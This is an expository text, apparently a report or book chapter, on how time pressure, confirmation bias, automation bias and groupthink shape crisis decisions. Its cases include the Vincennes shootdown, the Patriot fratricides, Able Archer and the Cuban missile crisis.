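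Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock (1977) compared several crises in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*. Integrative complexity is a score from 1 to 7 for the structure of a statement, regardless of its content. "Red is about to attack" would score 1 because it contains only one view. "Red may be about to attack, or may be reacting to our alert" contains two views and would score about 3. If the statement also explained how each side's alert was reinforcing the other's, it would score about 5. Statements at the top of the scale fit such connections into a wider framework.

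Suedfeld and Tetlock scored the complexity of leaders' messages in five crises. Two ended in war (1914 and Korea in 1950) and three did not (Morocco in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). The messages were less complex in the crises that ended in war. Complexity also fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax, but rose as the Cuban crisis approached its own.

The finding fits the idea that pressure simplifies leaders' thinking and that simpler thinking leads to war. But the decision to fight may come first. Leaders who have already made it no longer need to weigh alternatives, and they have every reason to sound resolute. A third possibility is that an opponent who refuses all compromise causes both the blunt messages and the war. A later study by Suedfeld and Susan Bluck, *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (1988), makes the second explanation more plausible.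 It examined nine such attacks and found that the attackers' complexity had dropped in the weeks beforehand. Attackers largely choose their own date, so a shortage of time probably doesn't explain the drop.

Suedfeld and Tetlock did not measure R or A for any of their five crises, so their comparison is only indirect evidence about time pressure. Kennedy's advisers may have kept several views in mind because they had a week to deliberate, or because both governments were looking for a way out.

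### What a dataset of crises can and cannot show

A larger sample helps with some of these problems. The 185 cases that Brecher and Wilkenfeld studied are part of the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which now covers close to 500 crises since the end of the First World War. For each state in a crisis, researchers code the trigger, the state's main response, the number of days between the two and how much violence the state used.

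Wilkenfeld (1991), in *Trigger-Response Violence in Foreign Policy Crises*, found that states mostly respond to violent triggers with violence and to non-violent triggers without it. This makes any link between quick responses and violence hard to interpret, because a state under attack has reason to respond both quickly and with force.

Quick responses could be violent more often than slow ones even if speed had no effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 crises begin with an attack and 100 begin without one. States that are attacked use force 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time, however long they take to respond. But 80 of the 100 attacked states respond quickly, compared with only 20 of the others. Of the 100 quick responses, 68 are violent (64 + 4), compared with 32 of the 100 slow ones (16 + 16). The quick responses are violent more than twice as often because more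 of them follow an attack.

Analysts can correct for this by comparing only crises with similar triggers, but the dataset still records how long leaders took, not how long they had or needed. Because it counts in days, it cannot distinguish a decision made in six minutes from one made over an afternoon. It also probably leaves out false alarms that duty officers dismiss within ten minutes. The data are therefore better suited to questions about days and weeks than to questions about launch on warning, where leaders have only minutes to decide.

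### Fifteen minutes as president

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the American president's launch codes, comes closer to those minutes. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed it, and ran their study with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They interviewed the participants afterwards and deposited transcripts of what people did and said in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), with release delayed until December 2025.

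In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, the journalist Julian Borger (2021) describes trying the simulation. He is sitting at the president's desk when a siren sounds and an officer leads him to a lift. In the situation room, a voice tells him that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. Another voice tells him that helicopters are coming to evacuate him. A clock shows 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and a general says that all the land-based missiles will be lost if he has not decided by the time it reaches zero.

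A silent aide then lays out three options. A limited strike on Russian missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases would kill 5 to 15 million people. A fuller strike on military targets would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest would also hit war industries and the Russian leadership, and would kill 30 to 45 million. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic for part of the time. When Borger asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning, his aides could not rule it out.

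Most participants chose to retaliate, but accounts differ on how many. Press reports give 90% of 79 participants, while *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of a podcast interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds. The figures may cover different groups or use different definitions of a launch. Borger rejected every option on the sheets and told his aides to strike Russia's remaining weapons, but only after warheads had landed and confirmed the warning. Researchers could reasonably count that as either a launch or a decision to wait.

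It is also unclear how much time pressure contributed to people's decisions. In a 2024 seminar abstract from the Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt describe one experiment and two controlled observations but don't explain what the experiment varied. None of these accounts mentions a group that had more time. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether people launched because they were rushed or because a general was urging them on, or whether they would have retaliated even after a day's thought. The list of options also matters. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report from related research that more people hold back when the list includes not launching. A useful comparison would keep the siren, the general and the three sheets of paper, but give some participants an hour to decide.

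Participants' accounts resemble the laboratory findings on early commitment. Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to end the experience. The simulation also shows how a crisis can lengthen R while A shrinks. Borger, playing the president, took a few minutes to remember that he could order the siren off, and he worried that he had missed something important in the noise.

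In a lecture summarised by the Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner argued from the simulation and a separate survey experiment that emotion and intuition dominate such choices and that leaders may form their preferences on the spot. The interviews make this believable, but the launch rate is weaker evidence, because a president who calmly applied the threshold rule from the worked example could also launch if the warning seemed reliable enough.

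The general's clock was a deadline only for saving the land-based missiles. American submarines could still retaliate after the silos were destroyed, and Borger's order made use of that. Participants who treated zero on the clock as their last chance to act may have been under more time pressure than the situation required.

### Experts who decide well at speed

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, has made the best case that fast decisions can be good. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions in difficult incidents. The commanders had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of those decisions. More often, recognising a familiar kind of situation brought a workable action to mind. If there was time, they imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem,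 they adjusted the action or moved on to another.

In this account, three of the supposed symptoms of haste (few options, little search and reliance on familiar patterns) are how skilled people normally work. But the commanders were recalling incidents afterwards and may have remembered them as more orderly than they were, and the interviews could not establish whether a slower method would have saved more buildings. Chess allows a better test because analysts can judge each move. Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall (1988), in *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess*, found that fast play reduced the quality of weaker players' moves more than that of strong players' moves.

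Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of intuition, to study when such judgements deserve trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuitions deserve trust only when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen next and people have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders get this practice because they see many fires and soon learn, for example, whether a floor held. Klein and Kahneman also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition is met.

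American warning officers meet these conditions for one part of their work, recognising false alarms. The threat conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted gave them repeated practice in judging suspicious data, with a clear answer each time, so they could become very good at it. But no officer has seen data from a real large-scale missile attack, so none can have learned from experience how it differs from a convincing error.

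Presidents have far less practice. Borger reports that the Nuclear Biscuit researchers found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision, though others sometimes joined table-top exercises or sent someone in their place. More drills would shorten R by helping a president learn what the options are and who is speaking. Not all of them need to run at full speed. In *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments*, Cleotilde Gonzalez (2004) had people run a simulated water-distribution system. Those who had practised slowly did better at high speed than those who had practised fast, even though the fast group had completed more rounds. In a nuclear drill, though, the feedback can come only from the people who wrote the scenario, so a president could practise until the choice felt familiar and still have learned only how the designers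 expect Russia to behave.

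## Confirmation bias and trust in machine advice

A president who had practised on such scenarios would meet a real alarm with firm expectations about Russia. People need expectations to make sense of a few marks on a screen, but expectations can lead to confirmation bias, which is seeking, noticing or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Software that advises commanders might correct this by pointing to something they had overlooked. It might also cause new errors through automation bias or the opposite, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's output when it deserves trust.

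### When holding on to a belief is reasonable

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis argued that some resistance to new evidence is rational. Single reports are often wrong or ambiguous, and an officer who changed his mind with each one could never act. Scientists also keep a well-supported theory when one experiment disagrees with it, and usually the experiment is at fault. Jervis warned against judging open-mindedness by results, because leaders who were right about an opponent were often as stubborn as those who were wrong.

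Suppose, with invented numbers, that Blue's commander has good grounds for thinking the radar contact is 90% likely to be an attack aircraft (odds of 9 to 1). He then learns that it is climbing, and airliners approaching this coast climb four times as often as attackers do. The odds fall to 9 to 4, or 69%, so he should be less sure but still think an attack more likely than not. A colleague who started at even odds should now put the chance at 20%. The two would disagree about what the contact is after seeing the same reading, without either being biased.

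To show confirmation bias, an investigator needs signs that the commander treated evidence differently depending on which side it favoured. Stubbornness or a mistake is not enough. The commander might hear that an aircraft is "climbing" and not lower his estimate of the chance of an attack at all, or remember the report as "descending". He might double-check only the reports that contradict him, or look only for signs of an attack. Or he might count an unanswered radio call as proof of hostility, even though airliners often fail to answer too. Jervis was especially concerned about this last mistake, in which people use a belief to interpret an ambiguous fact and then treat the fact as fresh support for the belief.

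### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. Officers of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, watched Western capitals for signs such as ministry lights on late at night, unusual movements of officials and blood drives.

This design was biased because Moscow asked for signs of an attack and not for signs that nobody was planning one. Lights in government offices also stay on late when officials are finishing a budget. If a sign is as common in ordinary times as before a war, a hundred reports of it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later described colleagues sending alarming reports that they did not believe, because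 Moscow had asked for them. The reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears. These officers already disbelieved their own reports, so training them to think more clearly would not have helped. Moscow needed to ask a different question and make it safe for officers to answer "nothing to report".

The secret American review of 1990 also described a KGB computer model that compared the two superpowers' strength using some 40,000 weighted items. The model set the United States at 100. Soviet experts thought their country was safe at about 60, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. Soviet officials had chosen the items and the weights, so the score was not an independent check on what they already feared, even though it looked objective.

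Soviet leaders did have reasons to be afraid. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners thought these could reach Moscow within about ten minutes. The leaders also remembered 1941, when Stalin dismissed warnings of the German invasion.

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its foreign stations a telegram during the exercise, wrongly telling them that American bases had gone on alert. Moscow suggested that the alert might be the start of a countdown to an attack or a response to the recent bombing of an American barracks in Beirut. Soviet commanders readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in West Germany, learned of unusual Soviet activity and advised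 against raising the American alert in response. The 1990 review called his decision fortunate, though he had made it without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 reviewers took the danger seriously. Vojtech Mastny, in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009), and Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Warsaw Pact records to argue that Soviet leaders did not mistake the exercise for a real attack. The telegram supports them to some extent, since someone in Moscow was still considering innocent explanations. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported no preparations for war.

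The readied aircraft are the best evidence for the opposing view, because Moscow did not publicise the measures and so was probably not staging them for effect. But commanders can ready aircraft without believing that war is likely. In the earlier example of the American bombers, a 5% chance of attack was enough to justify starting the engines. Soviet commanders may have thought an attack improbable and still taken precautions that could have frightened their adversary.

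American analysts may have had a confirmation bias too. In a 1984 intelligence estimate, they judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, and the 1990 review criticised such estimates as overconfident. Analysts who were sure Moscow knew the United States would never strike first could dismiss nearly any sign of Soviet fear as propaganda. RYAN is good evidence that an organisation can collect intelligence in a biased way, but it does little to show that the bias nearly started a war.

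### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The case of the USS Vincennes is better documented. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar tracks with other data and displayed them to the crew, kept a recording. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared that recording with the crew's testimony.

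The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American commanders had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. During the air engagement one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat centre.

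| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact 47 nautical miles away, sending a transponder code of the civilian type | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin, and nobody answers |
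| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; still only the civilian-type code | The supervisor reports a military code linked to F-14s; an operator tags the contact "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet, still climbing | The captain decides not to fire at 20 miles; one operator later recalls reporting a descent |
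| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Crew members report falling altitude; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Several men later recall an aircraft at 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The mistaken military code had a technical cause. The supervisor selected the contact as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that queried transponders did not follow the aircraft and kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The flight was also late, so it did not match the timetable.

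The reported descent is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept track of contacts, used every gap on the crowded voice circuit to call out that the aircraft was losing altitude, though his own display would have shown it climbing. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator might have misread his display, or his listeners might have mistaken the falling range he called out for altitude. Faulty memory also contributed, since some of the men recalled 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

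Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Fogarty thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, but added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Two senior officers who endorsed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending had mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't. He pointed out that the contact would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, and that Rogers had no time left to resolve the doubt.

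The crew's errors also reached the public. Crowe first said the aircraft had been diving outside the airline corridor, but Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the recording, Crowe's account would have been very difficult to correct.

### Confirmation bias or algorithm aversion?

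By the tests above, the altitude reports are strong evidence of confirmation bias if the coordinator really misread his display. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence failed another test by passing the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. He told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made them.

Crowe's own reasoning has a related weakness. He argued that a civilian code and a position inside an airline corridor proved little, because an attacker could use both as a disguise. That is true, but they are still some evidence that an aircraft is an airliner. If nearly all airliners send such a code and only half of attackers do, receiving it should halve the odds of an attack. Crowe also noted that the Iranian fighters that threatened American ships that April sent no code at all. He meant that the absence of a military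 code was not reassuring, but the same fact suggests that Iranian attackers did not usually pose as airliners.

Rogers is harder to fault. He had held his fire at 20 miles, and by the time he decided to fire, his officers had given him two false reports that pointed to an attack. A captain can't recheck everything his crew tells him during a gun battle.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the same shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Their account goes further than the US Department of Defense inquiry supports. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a civilian-type code,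 and the crew had to work out what these meant.

A weaker version of the claim holds up. The crew had accurate data from a machine and acted on what colleagues told them instead. But "aversion" suggests they looked at the data and distrusted it, and the air defence adviser apparently did not look. The large screens he and Rogers were watching could not show altitude in real time.

The machine also helped spread the crew's mistake. Once an operator had typed "F-14" onto the large screen, the supervisor's mistaken guess appeared there alongside radar data, and officers who trusted the screen were relying on that guess. Crist wrote that entering the label in the system had made it a "positive, authoritative identification".

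For this reason, it may be more useful to ask how the equipment was built than which bias the crew had. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the choices procurement officials and contractors made about software development were central to the accident. The query device that did not follow its target and the screen that did not show altitude both fit his argument, and Fogarty recommended that the navy look at changing both.

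### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, American crews made the opposite mistake. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington research organisation.

Patriot, like Aegis, can identify a target and fire at it with no human action, or identify the target and leave the decision to fire to a person. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes much of the Patriot crews' behaviour to the army. The army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default because crews have very little time to engage a ballistic missile. Its training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt the system. In some of the incidents, Patriot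 was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the engagement, and that person approved firing on a track the system had misidentified.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in 2004. Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

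According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, General Michael Vane, then head of the army's air defence branch, worried about an "unwarranted trust in automation" among Patriot crews and had the Army Research Laboratory investigate. But a crew can accept a wrong output without trusting the machine too much. If a system classifies 999 targets in 1,000 correctly, a crew that relies on it may be acting sensibly and will still occasionally kill people on its own side. Before calling that bias, an investigator has to know how reliable the system was and what the crew could have checked in a minute. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found a chain of human and machine failures that included the displays, the software and the operating rules, according to CSET's summary. Ding, again emphasising development, traces the computer malfunction to a disconnect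 between Patriot's army users and its software contractors, which a better organisational culture in the army would not have fixed.

These cases offer conflicting lessons about how much to trust machines in general. An order to believe the Aegis display might have saved Flight 655, but an order to believe Patriot would not have saved the Tornado. Petrov did well to doubt his system because he could say what was wrong with its report. Both shootdown crews would have benefited from more specific instructions to check whether the aircraft was climbing and, if they had a minute to spare, to use it to see whether the classification changed.

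### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Accidents are a poor guide to how common these errors are, because nobody investigates when a crew relies on a machine and is right. Experiments can compare cases where the machine is right with cases where it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 finished the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

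Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback. They then judged ten aircraft with some of the features hidden, and had 10 or 7 seconds for each. Then they received advice and could change their answer.

The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Combining these three factors gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants were told that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

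Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could have checked the answer themselves. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures understate the error, because the total appears to include trials in which the advice was right and the error was impossible. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. By both measures, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

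The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, not a significant difference. They conclude that people discount right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice, but the measure does not really support this. It counts anyone who received right advice and did not switch, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. If about half of the trials had right advice, people "rejected" it in roughly nine in ten of those trials, which is plausible only if many of them already agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

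The cadets did respond sensibly to what they heard about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Neither factor made a significant difference in the comparison group. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI and more worried about its dangers.

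Part of the gap may come from skill. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets managed 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a supposedly extensively tested adviser, even though the researchers had set its advice to be wrong about half the time. Some of what the study counts as automation bias was therefore reasonable. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

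Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one academy and mostly men, while the comparison group came from the public in nine countries and was mostly women. The comparison group answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the task did not change, but using fallible chatbots during that time could have made anyone warier of confident answers from a machine.

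The task was also much simpler than the one on the Vincennes. Nobody was shooting, no colleagues were shouting and each picture showed one aircraft. The experiment cannot show what time pressure does, because every judgement had a time limit and the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. It also did not test errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine did not flag it.

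The larger survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to a peak of 25% among those with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to aversion at the bottom, overreliance in the middle and better judgement at the top. But some of the changes may have been improvements, so the figures show how readily people took advice, not how often they were wrong to take it. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions entirely correctly.

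Neither study deals with the more worrying possibility that an AI might confirm a person's mistake. If a participant wrongly took a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI agreed, he kept his answer, so the researchers recorded no automation bias, even though he may well have become more certain. This is the situation closest to the Vincennes, where the crew already believed there was an F-14 before they saw one on the screen.

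### Advice before or after a first judgement

Whether people see a machine's advice before or after forming their own view affects which belief they hold on to. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises three experiments on time pressure. In one, Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were better at moving away from it when it was wrong. In another, Cao and colleagues had people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to change their answer to match it.

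In both experiments, people who were short of time tended to stay with whatever came first. A hurried commander is therefore likely to let early advice replace his own judgement and to ignore advice that comes late. If the software is usually more reliable than he is, showing its advice first will probably lead to better decisions on average, but he will be less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

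Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's does not solve this. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, it can make them less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong. It may also slow them down. In the third experiment, by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster and about as accurately when the advice came first. None of these participants were experts in their tasks, which included counting objects and predicting students' performance.

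Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 doctors and other medical providers a limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For some cases the providers had no AI support, for some they saw a summary of the patient's information, and for the rest they saw the summary and then a recommendation. The recommendation was occasionally wrong, and it appeared at the end of the case, when many providers had already formed a view. They made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support, and took no longer. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the study was too small to show that the recommendation made the difference. Some providers used the recommendation to check their own decision, as a commander ideally would, while others complained that it could bias them.

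This kind of check works only if the software reaches its answer independently of the crew. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Blue's commander thinks the contact is 70% likely to be hostile and consults software that is right 90% of the time about both attackers and airliners. The chance of an attack falls to 21% if the software labels the contact an airliner and rises to 95% if it labels it hostile. But if the software takes the crew's label as an input and in effect repeats it, its answer adds no evidence and he should stay at 70%, even though the answer would look the same on the screen as an independent one.

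Designers could have the software classify a contact from the sensor data before it uses anything the crew has entered, and mark on the display which labels people typed in. The software could also show the sensor reading that least fits what the crew believes. On the Vincennes that reading was the altitude, and Rogers would have needed only a second to read "climbing" next to "F-14" on a display.

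## Groupthink among leaders and their advisers

Aboard the Vincennes, mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending reached the captain because nobody who passed them on had checked the altitude. Leaders who have hours or days to decide usually call in advisers, partly hoping that one of them will catch that kind of mistake. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Irving Janis argued that a close-knit group may instead let such mistakes through because it pursues agreement at the expense of examining alternatives, a tendency he called groupthink.

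### Janis's theory

Janis described a causal chain. Certain conditions lead members to seek agreement, which produces a set of symptoms. The group then deliberates badly, and a bad decision becomes more likely. By 1982 the theory had these parts:

| Stage | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A cohesive group; insulation from outsiders; a leader who promotes a favoured option; no methodical procedure for weighing options; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs; high stress from an outside threat; low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure |
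| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability; unquestioned belief in the group's morality; explaining away warnings; stereotypes of the opponent; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Defects in deliberation | Too few alternatives; too little thought about objectives; no examination of the favoured option's risks; no second look at rejected options; a poor search for information; biased handling of that information; no fallback plan |

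Janis considered cohesion the most important cause of groupthink. He thought groupthink occurred only in cohesive groups, though a cohesive group with good decision-making habits could avoid it. Stress makes groupthink more likely because people take comfort in agreeing with one another when they face a frightening choice and have little hope of finding anything better than the leader's idea. Janis treated time pressure mainly as part of this stressful situation.

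A group that has run out of time will also consider few alternatives and make no fallback plan, so these defects alone don't establish groupthink. An investigator also needs signs that members stopped looking for alternatives because they wanted to agree.

### Other reasons why a group agrees

Suppose Blue's five ministers meet the morning after the shot and all support moving more missiles forward. They may each have read the same strong evidence and reached the same sensible conclusion, which is ordinary agreement. Or three of them may think the move is a mistake but say nothing because the prime minister has already announced it. That is obedience, which can happen even if the ministers don't like one another.

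Ministers discussing a military move might talk each other into a stronger position. If their average support for the move rose from 6 out of 10 before the meeting to 8 afterwards, psychologists would call the shift group polarisation. It can happen among strangers with no leader, because members of a group that already leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side. In groupthink, ministers keep their doubts to themselves, or never form them, because they value the group's unity. The minutes of the meeting could look the same in both cases.

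This confusion affects Janis's own examples. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research (Esser, 1998), describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley. He found that in two of Janis's main cases, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, members went along in public without privately accepting the decision. Janis had mostly assumed that members came to believe in what they were doing.

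### The Bay of Pigs and the Executive Committee

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" In *Groupthink*, an early draft of his argument, Janis answered that stupidity could not be the reason, since Kennedy's advisers included some of the most able people ever to serve an American government.

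Janis thought President Kennedy and his advisers had protected one another from doubt about the Bay of Pigs invasion. The planners assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains, but about 80 miles of swamp and rough country lay in the way. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, opposed the invasion in writing but kept quiet in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told him to stop pressing his objections. Janis's term for this role was "mindguard", a member who shields the group from dissent.

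Janis's model of good practice was the Executive Committee, or ExComm, which advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy brought in outside experts and stayed away from some meetings so that members would speak freely. The committee split into groups to write the cases for an air strike and a naval blockade, and each group criticised the other's paper. Many of the same men had attended the Bay of Pigs meetings, so Janis could argue that procedure made the difference, rather than the quality of the people.

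Other factors complicate the comparison. Kennedy inherited the Bay of Pigs invasion plan from the previous administration, along with CIA officials who had spent months preparing it. Secrecy also kept critics out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to let his department's own intelligence chief study the plan. Excluding critics in this way could have damaged the decision even if the advisers had disliked one another. Roderick Kramer (1998), who reviewed records released after Janis wrote, argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained more than groupthink did.

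### What the tapes changed

Kennedy secretly recorded many ExComm meetings, and the tapes have changed the other half of the contrast. On 16 October, the first day, the discussion turned quickly to which targets to bomb, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. The group spent little time considering whether to leave them in place or approach Moscow privately. McCauley, whose analysis did not depend on the full set of tapes, had already classed the rapid agreement on a tough military response as groupthink, and only the later choice of a blockade as careful deliberation.

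The recordings also show that Kennedy was less of a neutral chairman. On 27 October he argued repeatedly that the United States would find it hard to refuse a trade for its missiles in Turkey, and most of his advisers resisted. That evening he met a handful of them, and they agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove those missiles. They did not tell the rest of the committee. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library who worked from the tapes, found that Robert Kennedy had been far more hawkish than he suggested in his memoir, which Janis had relied on.

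So an option that most of the committee wanted to drop survived because the leader pressed for it, and a small, insulated group acted on it in secret. Janis's theory treats both the leader's pressure and the group's insulation as warning signs of groupthink. They may still be bad habits on average, since a president more eager to bomb could have used the same control to keep the blockade from being considered.

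The tapes are not enough to judge how well the committee worked without Kennedy in the room, because many of those meetings took place at the State Department, where he had no recording system.

### Tests on other crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, counted how many of the seven defects occurred in presidents' handling of each of 19 crises since the Second World War. Outside experts rated how each outcome affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to turn out worse on both.

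This correlation supports only the last link of the chain, from defects in deliberation to poor outcomes. It doesn't show that a wish for agreement caused the defects, and some crises may have been hard enough to produce both poor deliberation and a poor outcome. Historians who know that a decision ended badly also look harder for the warnings that leaders ignored, so their hindsight may have produced the correlation.

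In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) checked the study against new evidence on the missile crisis, the best documented of its cases. He concluded that the study's sources were incomplete and questioned its findings and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) returned to the case in the same journal issue, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If the sources for the best-known crisis were inadequate, there is even less reason to trust the scores for more obscure ones.

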